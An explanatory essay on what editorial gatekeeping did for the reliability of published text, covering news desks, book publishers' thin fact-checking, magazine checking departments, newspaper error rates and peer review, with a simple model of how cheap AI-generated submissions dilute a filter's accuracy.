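# What editorial gatekeeping did for reliability, and what could replace it for AI-generated text

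## What is editorial gatekeeping, and how does a filter work?

Editorial gatekeeping is deciding which texts reach the public, and in what state. Gatekeepers are people or organizations that can keep a text from publication or sale, such as literary agents, book editors, journal editors and their specialist advisers, newspaper news desks and bookshop buyers. For centuries most published writing had to get past at least one of them, partly because paper, printing and shelf space cost money and somebody had to choose what to spend it on. Online publication removed most of the cost of distribution, and language models, the AI systems that write fluent prose on request, have since removed much of the labor of writing.

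"Gatekeeping" covers at least seven different jobs, and several of them have little to do with whether a text is true. We have to separate these jobs before we can say what editors did that readers miss now that anyone can produce fluent text at almost no cost.

### Where the word comes from

The term "gatekeeping" comes from research on food. During the Second World War, the psychologist Kurt Lewin wanted to know why American families ate what they ate, and how to change it. His *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* drew on interviews with 107 housewives in a Midwestern town. He reasoned that a family eats most of the food that reaches its table, so he set out to explain how it gets there. Food comes through channels (the shop, the garden, home canning), and at each step somebody decides whether to let it through. Lewin called this person the gatekeeper. In the families he studied,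 the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife, so anyone hoping to change a family's diet had to understand her.

David Manning White, who had known Lewin at the University of Iowa, applied the idea to newspapers. For *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first printed in 1950), he studied the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper, who chose national and international stories from the dispatches of three news agencies. For one week in February 1949, the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", saved every dispatch he rejected and wrote his reason on it at the end of each night. He used about a tenth of what came in. White tallied 1,333 reasons for rejection. In 640 cases Mr. Gates had no room. He found 104 stories uninteresting and 80 dull, vague or slow, marked 18 "B.S.", and wrote "He's too Red" on another. None of the reasons in the tally mentions checking whether a story was true. When White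 later asked how he judged stories, Mr. Gates named clarity, conciseness and angle.

Mr. Gates may have reasonably trusted the agencies to check their own stories, but then any checking happened before the stories reached him. Reese and Ballinger, in *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, criticise White for crediting one editor with too much power. Mr. Gates mostly chose between near-identical versions of the same stories, and later researchers found that his mix of subjects largely copied the mix the agencies supplied. Power over a text is usually spread along a line of gatekeepers like this, each of whom sees only what the earlier ones let through.

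### From author to shop

Mainstream publishers in Britain and the United States don't accept manuscripts straight from unknown authors, so someone who has written a first novel or memoir for general readers needs a literary agent. Agents represent writers for a commission of about 15%. A large agency receives up to 15,000 submissions a year (Phillips, 2020, *The Modern Literary Agent*). Agents reject nearly all of them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside a literary agent's mailbox* (2010), the agent Nathan Bransford returned from holiday to 327 queries from a single week and answered four positively, without yet offering to represent anyone. An agent who likes the opening chapters asks for the whole manuscript, then works on it with the author, sometimes line by line, before showing it to editors. Agents earn nothing until a publisher signs, so they have a strong reason to consider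 whether the book will sell.

At Penguin Random House UK, every new book begins with a judgement about "the value of the work and its market opportunity", according to *Publishing principles* (2025), the company's guidance to its staff. The editor looks into the author's background and takes the proposal to an acquisitions meeting, where colleagues from across the division debate it. If they approve it, the author signs a contract promising that the text will contain nothing inaccurate or defamatory.

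The checks a finished manuscript gets depend on the book. *The Publishing Process*, by Owen, a long-serving editor of the *Writers' & Artists' Yearbook*, describes a commissioning editor who reads the manuscript, suggests rewrites and, if needed, arranges a libel check or a close fact-check. Academic and educational manuscripts often go to two or more outside readers. A copy-editor then checks the text for sense, grammar, spelling and consistency, and makes sure the tables and notes are complete and match the text. At Penguin Random House, the copy-editor is typically a freelancer whom the company has vetted (Bethea, 2023, *How PRH Turns Your Manuscript into a Printed Book*). A proofreader reads the typeset pages, the author and designer check them again, and finished copies arrive at the warehouse six weeks before release. The whole process takes about a year. Access to high-street shops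 is one of the main things a publisher can offer that an author working alone can't easily get.

Many people read that manuscript closely, but most were judging whether it would sell, whether it read well or whether it could lead to a lawsuit.

### Seven jobs under one word

People in publishing tend to treat these kinds of work as one. Ashutosh Ghildiyal, an executive at Integra, which sells services to publishers, argues that gatekeeping is the defining function of scholarly publishers and describes it as stewardship of quality, integrity and trust. His opinion may be right, but it's hard to test until someone specifies which kind of work it refers to.

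Some filtering happens before an editor sees a submission. Writing a book or running a study takes months and rejection is likely, so many people with little to offer never try. This effect, *deterring*, depends more on effort and discouragement than on anything an editor does, and it is fragile. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42% after the release of ChatGPT, according to *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026), a mathematical model of what journals can still vouch for.

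*Selecting* means accepting some of the texts that arrive and refusing the rest. Mr. Gates kept a tenth of his wire copy, and Bransford answered four of 327 queries. Selection can follow any criterion. Mr. Gates gave his dislike of stories about suicide as a reason for turning one down.

*Improving* a text, which copy-editors and increasingly agents do, can change how it is received without changing whether it is true. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language edit and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. The edit may have made the contributions easier to see.

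*Verifying* is the job most people associate with editors, and the one done least consistently. Publishers check medical and legal books carefully. Owen writes that if a book gives drug dosages, the publisher may ask the author to confirm every fact again at the author's own expense, or hire a checker and perhaps charge the fee to the author's advance. For other books, the only safeguard may be the author's promise in the contract.

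A publisher can be sued along with the author for printing a libel, so *taking legal responsibility* gives it a reason to pay a lawyer to read the manuscript. The lawyer looks for particular legal risks. Penguin Random House UK lists libel, breaches of privacy and data protection, infringement of intellectual property, contempt of court and other unlawful material. A false statement about the Bronze Age can pass a legal review because it injures nobody who can sue.

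*Certifying* is the signal readers get when a known gatekeeper lets a text through. Phillips quotes the agent Carole Blake, who said a publisher receiving a book from an agent knows the writer has "passed through at least one level of screening". A publisher's name on a book's spine gives readers similar assurance, as does the label "peer-reviewed", which means that specialists in the field assessed the paper. Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, estimates that researchers published almost 9,000 articles a day in 2023, far more than anyone can read, so scientists need some quick sign of what deserves attention. Some advocates of open science want to abolish gatekeepers, whom they see as undemocratic and opaque. Desmond accepts that gatekeeping excludes by definition and often falls short of its ideals, but argues that without it, readers would rely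 on citation counts or search rankings, which create their own hierarchies.

The last job, *correcting afterwards*, begins once the text is published. Penguin Random House UK tells its staff to acknowledge significant errors promptly online and to fix them in later editions where appropriate. If a cookery book gave a dangerously short canning time, its readers would depend on the publisher still having someone to take complaints.

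AI writing affects these jobs unevenly. A language model does much of the copy-editor's surface work at very little cost, which weakens the deterrent. But producing a fluent draft doesn't mean that the model has verified anything, accepted liability or committed to issuing corrections.

### Reliable, popular, human-written

People arguing about AI-generated text also tend to confuse three properties of a text. Its *reliability* is how far a reader can count on its factual claims being true. Its *popularity* is how many people like it or buy it. Its *provenance* is where it came from and how it was made, including whether a person or a machine chose the words.

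Raynor Winn's memoir *The Salt Path* is an example of how neither high sales nor a human author can establish whether a book is true. Winn describes walking the coast of south-west England with her ill husband after the couple lost their home. The book came out in 2018, years before a language model could write a passable one, and has sold 2 million copies in Britain, according to an Associated Press report (Pylas, 2025). In July 2025 the British newspaper *The Observer* alleged that Winn had fabricated key elements of the story, including how the couple lost the house, and cited medical experts who were sceptical about her husband's diagnosis. Winn calls the allegations "highly misleading", concedes some "mistakes", and has released documents that appear to show the diagnosis.

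The publisher's checks could not verify the story either. Macao News' *Probe exposes troubling inconsistencies behind Raynor Winn's bestseller The Salt Path* (2025) quotes a statement from Penguin listing a warranty of factual accuracy in the author's contract and a legal read, which Penguin called standard for most non-fiction. The warranty is the author's promise, and the legal read is a lawyer's opinion on the risk of a lawsuit, so neither is an independent check of the story.

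But a filter that rejects all machine-written work can also reject rigorous studies. Bichler and Gopal describe a twelve-week experiment in which 936 autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies, with code and data. In blinded comparisons, these scored higher than recent human preprints (papers posted before peer review) on experimental rigour and on how well the measurements supported the claims, but lower on novelty and significance.

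Provenance can still be evidence about reliability. If the machine-written submissions to a journal are sound less often than the human ones, knowing which is which helps the editor guess which are sound. But provenance is a proxy, so an editor who relies on it will misjudge careful authors who draft with AI and careless authors who don't, and its value as evidence changes whenever the models change.

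Agreement among experts is a form of popularity that people easily mistake for reliability. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) simulate peer review at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Their model defines a paper's quality as whatever all readers' judgements of it have in common, because the experiments they rely on measured only how far reviewers agree. They acknowledge that a taste shared by every reader therefore counts as quality, whether or not it is right.

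### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a filter has one task, to let sound texts through and keep unsound ones out, where "sound" means that a reader can rely on the main factual claims. Three numbers determine how good the accepted pile is. The base rate, *b*, is the share of submissions that are sound before anybody filters them. Then there are two pass rates: *s* is the share of sound submissions that the filter accepts, and *u* is the share of unsound submissions that it accepts by mistake. The result is

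share of accepted texts that are sound = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *u*)

The formula divides the number of sound texts that get through by the total number that get through. This is Bayes' theorem applied to manuscripts. Bichler and Gopal use the same quantity for journals and call it credibility. If a reader knows only that the journal endorsed a paper, the probability that the paper is genuine equals the genuine share of endorsed papers.

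The numbers in this example are invented. A publisher receives 1,000 submissions, of which 30% are sound. Its filter passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, so it accepts 240 sound texts and 140 unsound ones, and 63% of what it accepts is sound. Then another 2,000 submissions arrive that took little effort to write, and only 5% of them are sound. The staff work exactly as before.

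| | Original pool | 2,000 more, same filter | 2,000 more, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to read | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Sound submissions | 300 (30%) | 400 (13%) | 400 (13%) |
| Sound texts accepted | 240 (80%) | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
| Unsound texts accepted | 140 (20%) | 520 (20%) | 187 (7%) |
| All texts accepted | 380 | 840 | 507 |
| Share of accepted texts that are sound | 63% | 38% | 63% |

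The filter is as accurate as before, but an accepted text now has a 38% chance of being sound, down from 63%, because a smaller share of submissions is sound. More sound texts reach readers, 320 instead of 240, so a reader with some independent way of telling sound texts from unsound ones is better off. But most readers relied on the filter because they had no such way. And if the publisher has room for only 380 titles and draws them by lot from the 840 accepted, about 145 will be sound, far fewer than the original 240.

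To get back to 63%, the filter must pass only about 7% of unsound texts, down from 20%, while its staff read three times as many submissions without rejecting a larger share of the good ones. The reading alone takes a lot of time. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three reviews per paper at two hours each. At that rate, the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 took about 184,000 expert hours, three-quarters of which went to papers that the conference rejected.

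Continuing to accept the good texts is harder still. Judgements are noisy. In two experiments, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, and the second rejected about half of what the first had accepted. An editor who raises the bar also usually rejects more sound work. If the stricter filter passes only 60% of sound texts, *u* has to fall to about 5% to reach the same 63%, and the publisher rejects 160 sound manuscripts instead of 60.

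A filter multiplies the odds that a text is sound by *s*/*u*, which here is 80/20, or 4. The odds in the original pool are 3 to 7, so among the texts that pass they are 12 to 7, which means 63% are sound. A second filter with the same ratio, making independent mistakes, would multiply the odds by 4 again and raise the share to 87%, though only 64% of the sound texts would pass both. If the two filters miss the same errors, the second adds much less.

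A filter whose ratio is close to 1 barely changes the share of sound texts in a pool. Bichler and Gopal mention referees, in a journal that AI agents founded, who read only the text of each paper and flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected ones. The referees passed corrected drafts only 1.2 times as often as flawed ones, which would raise a pool from 30% sound to about 34%, though the sample is tiny. The same logic applies to the chain that took a manuscript from author to shop. An agent who picks what will sell, or a wire editor who picks what will fit, improves reliability only to the extent that true texts sell or fit better than false ones. A long chain of gatekeepers can therefore be very selective and still do little for reliability.

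The three numbers also change in practice. Clumsy prose used to accompany careless work often enough that editors could treat it as a warning. Bichler and Gopal observe that weak manuscripts now arrive in fluent prose, with citations that pass automated checks. An editor who still gives credit for polish will therefore let more of them through, which raises *u*. In Bichler and Gopal's model, when reviewers reward polish and it becomes easier to produce, honest authors also do better by shifting effort from research to presentation. A review process that did no harm when polish took more work can then start to do harm, even if reviewers behave exactly as before.

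The filter's own failures can lower the base rate. Authors value a journal's endorsement because readers trust it. As junk gets through, readers discount the endorsement, and serious authors have less reason to put up with the delay of submitting. Some stop, so good work makes up a smaller share of submissions. The same pass rates then produce a worse set of accepted papers, and readers discount the endorsement further. In Bichler and Gopal's model, this decline need not be gradual. They prove that past a certain load of junk, the outcome in which good authors keep submitting disappears all at once, leaving a journal whose endorsement is worthless. Their theorem is about a simplified journal, and how much junk it would take to do this to a real one is an open question.

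## What did book publishers, magazines and newspapers check?

How many false statements a filter lets through depends on what its staff look for, and book publishers, magazines and newspapers looked for different things. The bestselling American author Ryan Holiday saw some of this difference in one manuscript. In 2015 he paid for an independent check of *Ego Is the Enemy*, a 58,000-word book built on stories from history, and he described the results in The Daily Beast's *Gay Talese Isn't Alone* (2016). The checker corrected a quotation from the financier Bernard Baruch and found that Benjamin Franklin never sent a letter Holiday said he had sent. The copy-editor mostly questioned Holiday's style. The publisher's lawyer wanted a milder word than "notorious" for a hedge fund and asked about the rights to two lines of song lyrics. After nearly a dozen passes by various readers, the designer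 making the book's trailer noticed that page 200 named the wrong university for the American football player Tom Brady.

Penguin, the publisher, had not asked for the check, and Holiday paid the $1,500 out of his advance. He wrote that in ten years in the industry he had never worked on a book that got more than a cursory check from its publisher.

### Books: the author answers for the facts

Fact-checking here means that someone who had no part in the writing goes back to the sources before publication. Wudan Yan, founder of the fact-checking agency Factual, insists in Nieman Storyboard's *A new freelance business works like a "dating app for fact-checking"* that the checker be someone other than the writer. Yan says writers who go over their own work are only double-checking it.

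Book publishers have never kept fact-checkers on staff, a book editor explained in HuffPost's *Should Publishers Trust Their Authors?*. Advertisers paid for magazines' large staffs, and book publishers had no advertisers. The editor gave more weight to the custom that a book belongs to its author, who usually keeps the copyright, and that an editor changes nothing without the author's consent. Because authors have the final say over the text, they also get most of the blame for it.

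Publishers write this custom into the contract. Along with the warranty of accuracy, the author usually gives an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the publisher's losses if the warranty turns out to be false. Most British houses include clauses on plagiarism and the soundness of the research, according to a freelance editor with several decades' experience, writing in the British trade magazine The Bookseller. The clauses make the author liable for errors but do not help find them, and many authors could not repay the cost of pulping an edition.

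Libel is the exception because the publisher can lose money too, so lawyers read a book more closely when the risk is higher. Holiday found his legal read easy because most of his subjects were dead. Memoirs get closer attention because they describe many living people. One editor told The Bookseller that lawyers inside and outside the company read them, and that the house encourages authors to record every change they make to disguise a person or an event. But a publisher that has doubts about a story can add a disclaimer and leave the story unchanged. Hadjimatheou (2025), in *So, what did the publisher actually know?*, took a long disclaimer and a medical note as hints that Penguin had some suspicion of problems with *The Salt Path*.

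British book publishers checked facts loosely in 2025, except for those their lawyers reviewed. Editors who spoke anonymously to The Bookseller said schedules were so tight that many of their colleagues treat fact-checking as optional. One, after nearly ten years on the same team, estimated having fact-checked about ten books and thought even that was probably too high. Another had worked at a small press and checked about a tenth of the facts in scholarly books, picking the ones that looked doubtful and checking more if those were wrong. This editor then moved to a larger publisher that expected its editors to trust eminent academics and journalists completely. A third editor queried a disproved theory about how the moon formed, but the publisher let the author keep it, and the book won an award.

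These accounts come from only a few anonymous editors, and people with complaints are more likely to talk. Still, the accounts fit Penguin's own description of what it did for *The Salt Path*. Only two publishers commented to The Bookseller, both university presses that use peer review. Manchester University Press said outside experts read all its books, including those for general readers, first as a proposal and again as a manuscript.

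### What a check costs, and who loses without one

Publishers usually explain the gap by the cost of fact-checking. The Editorial Freelancers Association's *2026 Rate Chart* (2026), based on a survey of its members, gives a median rate for fact-checking of $50 to $60 an hour in 2025, about the same as the $45 to $60 for copy-editing nonfiction. Fact-checking costs more overall because it takes more hours. Factual's *Hire a Fact Checker* lists a starting price of $12,000 for a nonfiction book of 70,000 to 80,000 words, which would buy at least 200 hours at the freelance rate. Copy-editing a 75,000-word book at the association's median of three to four cents a word costs $2,250 to $3,000, so a full check costs at least four times as much. A cheaper check is possible, as Holiday's $1,500 shows, but it buys far fewer hours.

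A publisher that released 200 nonfiction titles a year would spend $2.4 million checking them at Factual's starting price. Daniel Menaker, a former Random House publisher, told Publishers Weekly in 2010 that no publisher could check all its books and keep an economy of scale.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because some magazines paid for fact-checking. The literary agent Chris Parris-Lamb gives a better one in Columbia Journalism Review's *The perils of publishing without a fact-checking net* (2019). He says people subscribe to *The New Yorker* rather than to any one of its writers, while few readers can name their favourite author's publisher. An error in a magazine therefore damages the reputation its owner needs to sell the next issue, while an error in a book mostly damages the author's reputation. American courts have also generally not required publishers to check facts for their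 readers' sake.

So whether anyone checks a book has depended largely on the author's diligence and money. Naomi Klein, the Canadian writer and activist, told The Bookseller that she pays for magazine-style checking out of her advances, hiring three graduate students from the university where she works, and called it a privilege. The science journalist Charles Mann sent sections of one book to about 25 specialists. An author with a small advance and a close deadline may not hire checkers or consult specialists.

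### How four books went wrong

Charles Pellegrino's *The Last Train from Hiroshima* relied in part on a man who was apparently not present at events he claimed to have witnessed, and the publisher withdrew the book. An editor who wrote about the case in HuffPost admitted that he might well have accepted the story too, since Pellegrino had, or said he had, documents to support it. The missing check was a search of records other than those the witness or the author supplied.

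Jill Abramson, a former executive editor of *The New York Times*, wrote *Merchants of Truth* (2019) about the news business. Arielle Duhaime-Ross, a reporter at Vice, read an advance proof and listed what she called six errors and false implications about her. Another Vice employee objected to a passage that wrongly placed him at an Ebola clinic without protective gear. A phone call to each of them would probably have caught the mistakes.

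Naomi Wolf's *Outrages* (2019), about the Victorian persecution of gay men, needed a reader who knew English criminal law. Wolf thought "death recorded" in court records meant an execution. During a radio interview, the BBC broadcaster Matthew Sweet told her it meant that the judge had formally entered a death sentence he did not expect anyone to carry out. Errors in her book and several others that year set off a debate about who should pay for fact-checking, and a few nonfiction editors at major publishers began to provide it, according to History News Network's *Naomi Wolf's Book "Outrages" Sparks Debate Over Whether Publishers Should Take Responsibility*.

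Two people employed by Johann Hari checked his book *Magic Pill* (2024), as did a third who had worked for *The New Yorker* and was used by the publisher, Bloomsbury. The published text still contained false claims about the journalist Jay Rayner. Hari had admitted in 2011 to wrongdoing in his journalism, and the freelance editor in The Bookseller thinks this history made his book one of the rare ones whose budget might include a checker.

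Publishers' staff found none of these errors before the books or proofs were out. The people who found them usually appeared in the book or knew its subject, and errors in a book with no such readers can go uncorrected for years. Brian Tracy's *Eat That Frog!* takes its title from a remark it attributes to Mark Twain. Holiday found that Twain had never made it, and that almost nobody outside the website Quote Investigator had noticed, although the book's cover claims 1.5 million copies sold.

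### What publishers can say for themselves

These are the failures that made the news, and publishers can fairly point out that choosing the right people made some checking less necessary. They commissioned books from people who knew the subject, so the author's years of work stood in for the 200 hours an outside checker would have spent. They could also pick a copy-editor who knew the field. The freelance editor in The Bookseller gives the example of sending a book about Wagner to an opera lover. The best copy-editors look up sources as well as correct spelling, and their editing can make claims clearer and so easier to question.

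Publishers also have some incentive to protect their reputation and avoid unreliable books. Pulping and reprinting are expensive, and a discredited book embarrasses the publisher as well as the author. Michael Joseph, the Penguin imprint that later published *The Salt Path*, cancelled British publication of a book by Belle Gibson, a fraudulent Australian health blogger, because of concerns about the book. But this pressure works best when somebody has already raised a doubt.

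Choosing authors for their expertise makes books more reliable only as far as expertise is linked to accuracy. The same freelance editor says that link now matters less, because publishers increasingly commission people for their following on TikTok or YouTube. The size of a person's following may be unrelated to whether their facts are right. If the editor is right about the trend, publishers have been weakening the one check on accuracy that most of their books received.

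### How a magazine checker works

Magazines developed thorough fact-checking. Around 1912 the *New York World* set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, but it mostly caught fakery and printed apologies after publication. In 1923 the founders of *Time* created a research department to verify every word before the magazine went to press (*The Rise and Fall of Facts*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2019). *The New Yorker* followed after its 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay wrongly described her father, a schoolteacher, as a stevedore, and her mother threatened to sue. Early instructions to checkers, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, included the warning that "the writer is your natural enemy".

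At *The New Yorker*, the writer first hands over books, articles, emails, notes, tapes and phone numbers. The magazine began to insist on notes and tapes only in the mid-1990s, after a long libel case over quotations in a profile by Janet Malcolm. The checker then works out the basis for each statement in the piece. If the piece cites a geological report, the checker reads the report to see whether the writer understood it. Literary Hub's *From Fact-Checking to Fiction*, by a former checker, describes proofs with sentences underlined in several colours because they came from several sources.

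Checkers then try to phone everyone in the piece, quoted or not. They go over the substance of a quotation but never read it out. Peter Canby, who ran the department for many years, explains in *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker* that people who hear their own words tend to want them changed. The calls also let people object before publication. When the stakes are high or a source is weak, checkers look for corroboration or consult an expert.

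The checker then proposes correcting a claim, attributing it with "according to", adding a denial, or cutting the claim if nobody can establish it. Finally, the checker, editor, writer and head copy editor go through the piece page by page. This process also helps the publisher in court, since American law gives some protection to a publisher that made an honest and thorough effort to get the facts right.

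Fact-checking at The New Yorker takes a lot of work. The magazine had eight checkers before Tina Brown became its editor in 1992 and thirty by 2025, almost all of them full-time, according to *Trust is a fragile plant* (2025) by McIntosh, who heads the department. For a 17,000-word story about an Iraqi SWAT team, two checkers called 42 people, some of whom were in combat at the time. One checker spent six months on a story about the Church of Scientology and sent the church 938 questions, as Canby recounts in Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017). Accurate writing can also take a long time to check. Canby and a colleague spent two months on excerpts from Neil Sheehan's history of the Vietnam War and found nothing to correct.

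Even this doesn't catch everything. Canby calls the magazine's mistakes "inevitable and constant". *The New Yorker* ran an excerpt from Gay Talese's *The Voyeur's Motel* in 2016, and *The Washington Post* then showed that Talese's main source was unreliable. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had the largest checking department in the world, according to Poynter (2012), yet a star reporter there invented many of his stories. Checkers depend heavily on the writer's notes and contacts, so they are least likely to catch a writer who invents both.

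Checking shrank because it was expensive and readers couldn't see it. In 1996 *Newsweek* replaced its checkers with "reporter-researchers", who reported stories as well as checking them. *Time* kept its department but checked fewer stories, a decision its chief of reporters called "entirely budgetary". Within months *Newsweek* advised parents in a special issue that five-month-old babies could safely feed themselves chunks of raw carrot. A copy editor working on two articles at once had introduced the error, and the magazine recalled several hundred thousand copies because a baby could have choked. Most publications later skipped checking for online stories, which they can correct after publication.

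Craig Silverman, who wrote the Poynter article, had wrongly said in his 2007 book about media errors that *Time* closed its research department altogether. The mistake came to light five years later, after Poynter put an excerpt from it online. Silverman admitted that he should have rechecked the book's information before posting it.

### How often newspapers got it wrong

Newspapers had no time for this kind of checking. The reporter checked the facts, and then editors read the story for accuracy, style, taste and libel, often within hours. Researchers have measured how well this worked far more thoroughly than they have for books or magazines.

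The method dates from 1936, when Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local papers and asked the people cited in them to mark the errors. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes a larger study by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon, a former reporter. He sampled up to 400 locally written stories from each of 14 American papers, 4,800 in all, and sent each one to a main source with a questionnaire. He got 3,287 replies (68%). In 48% of the stories, the source found at least one factual error. Misquotations were the most common (21% of stories), followed by wrong headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%). Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the share of stories with errors at 61% when they include subjective errors, such as a missing fact or a sensational tone.

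The sources considered the average factual error fairly minor, rating it 2.8 on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). They are also interested parties, and they blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in 26% of the flawed stories but wrong information from a source in under 1%. Earlier research found that reporters often disputed the errors that sources reported. But when researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items for themselves, they found only 25 without an error, so the sources' view may not be far off.

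The error rate has also been fairly steady. Stray reproduces Maier's table of eight American studies from 1936 to 2005, in which between 41% and 61% of stories contained errors, though the studies didn't all count the same things. All of them predate the newsroom cuts after 2008, so they describe papers that still had their copy desks.

None of this shows how many more errors there would have been without editors. Sources for Swiss newspaper stories found factual errors in 60% of them, a higher rate than for American stories. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may be stricter, or that editing may explain the gap, since at least two full-time editors traditionally read an American story, while European reporters tend to review one another's work. Editors did little to stop errors that came from outside the newsroom. Barbara Baerns, who studied news agency copy in the German-speaking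 press, found that about 90% of it was correct, but that newspapers passed on the mistakes in the rest and multiplied them.

Maier then studied how often newspapers corrected their errors. In the study, which Slate reported in 2007, sources found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories from ten daily papers. The papers corrected 23 of those stories, just under 2%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. Most sources had never complained, but 130 said they had, and their complaints led to four corrections. Maier notes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that most American newspaper editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error. Because papers correct so few errors, a long corrections column may be a good sign. *The New York Times* averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine in 2004, by which time it was inviting readers to report mistakes by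 email and phone.

### Which of the seven jobs each trade did

| Job | Book publishers | Magazines with checkers | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring | Strong: long work, likely rejection | Strong: the writer knows a stranger will call the sources | Weak: errors rarely had consequences |
| Selecting | For sales, and for the author's expertise or following | For the editors' interests and, later, the news | For space and news value |
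| Improving | Yes, over months | Yes, over days or weeks | Yes, in hours |
| Verifying | Seldom, except at university presses and for some medical and legal books | Nearly every statement | By the reporter, with editors querying what looked odd |
| Taking legal responsibility | For libel, with the author promising to cover losses | Yes, and checking helped the defence | Yes, with editors reading for libel |
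| Certifying | Yes, though the imprint guaranteed less than readers assumed | Yes, with the most behind it | Yes, for stories that were often slightly wrong |
| Correcting afterwards | In reprints, or by withdrawing the book | Sometimes, usually after readers complained | About 2% of flawed stories |

Readers have tended to trust books more than magazines or newspapers, perhaps because books are permanent, but most books were checked the least. Someone who self-publishes a machine-drafted history of the Bronze Age goes without an editor's judgement of the author and a good copy-edit, but most publishers would not have fact-checked it either. A university press would at least have sent the manuscript to specialists.

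## How well does peer review catch errors and choose papers?

For most of their history, scientific journals did not use modern peer review. In 1731 the editor of a new journal, *Medical Essays and Observations*, began sending articles to people who knew the subject. According to Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, he wanted help choosing what to print rather than confirmation that it was right. The Royal Society of London, which had launched its *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, set up a committee in 1752 that voted on papers by secret ballot. Learned societies made more use of referees during the nineteenth century, and the editor of the *British Medical Journal* (now *The BMJ*) turned to outside reviewers in 1893. It took until the middle of the twentieth century for most reputable journals to adopt the practice. Godlee (2002), in *Making Reviewers Visible*, dates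 the present system in biomedicine to after the Second World War.

At a typical journal today, an editor reads each submission and either rejects it at once (a desk rejection) or sends it to at least two specialists. These reviewers, almost always unpaid and often anonymous, advise the editor to reject the paper, accept it or ask for changes. Bloom (2014), then executive editor of *The BMJ*, wrote in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that people who complain about rejections often confuse two decisions. One is whether the authors did the work properly and can support their conclusions, which only specialists can judge. The other is whether the paper is important enough, or suits the journal's readers well enough, to publish, which is usually the editor's choice. Researchers have tested how well journals make both decisions and whether the process improves the papers that get through.

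### Planted errors

Researchers who want to measure what share of errors reviewers catch have to plant some, because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary manuscript contains. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses in method, analysis and interpretation to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted but not yet printed. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and the 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retold the experiment as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, who says that a few reviewers found four or five errors and quite a lot found none.

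The experiment mainly tested two popular reforms. Some reviewers got the paper without its authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change helped, and reviewers in every group found about two errors on average.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for *The BMJ*. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They also found about one minor error per paper, according to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*. Some reviewers attended a training session or worked through a self-teaching package between papers, but this made only a slight difference. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training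 for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

Reviewers in Schroter's experiment noticed, on average, about 29% of the major errors in the first paper. At that rate, two reviewers working independently would both miss a given serious flaw about 50% of the time (0.71 × 0.71). The true figure is probably higher, because some errors are easier to see than others, so two reviewers tend to notice the same ones. The error that reviewers in the experiment noticed most often was biased randomisation (a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments). An editor can improve the odds by picking reviewers with different skills, such as a statistician and a clinician.

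The experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight, and Houghton notes that some recommended rejection before identifying every error. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Others may not have known much about clinical trials. But the test papers were also unusually bad. Reviewers had nine major errors to find, any of which could be a reason for rejection, while a real paper may have only one.

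Neither experiment included a copy of the paper without the planted errors, so the results show only how reviewers treat unsound work. Reviewers who rejected the flawed paper might have rejected the sound version too.

Reviewers also have limited time and evidence. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the untrained reviewers in Schroter's experiment spent an average of 108 minutes on a paper. Reviewers read the authors' account of an experiment and seldom see the laboratory notebooks or raw data, whereas a fact-checker at *The New Yorker* starts with the writer's notes and tapes. So reviewers can often tell when a described method is wrong, but they rarely find out when the authors did something different from what they described.

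Some errors therefore reach print in papers that matter. Among 127 articles on clinical trials that medical reviewers had used as evidence, 24 (19%) later had a published correction, according to *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*. Six of the 38 corrected errors were major, meaning they affected the study's main result and conclusions. These counts exclude errors that nobody noticed or that the journal didn't acknowledge.

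### Before and after review

Researchers can see what review adds by comparing a preprint with the version that a journal later publishes. *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles* (Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues, 2020) did this for biology papers first posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2016. Three evaluators checked each version against a list of details a reader needs to judge a result, such as the source of the reagents, the statistical test and whether the researchers had used blinding. The journal versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of these items than the preprints (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.0). The gap between preprints and unrelated journal articles was 5.0 points. Papers improved about as much in little-known journals as in prominent ones.

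The evaluators also found the journal versions easier to follow, by a larger margin. But they could usually recognise a journal article by its typesetting, which may have influenced their more subjective ratings.

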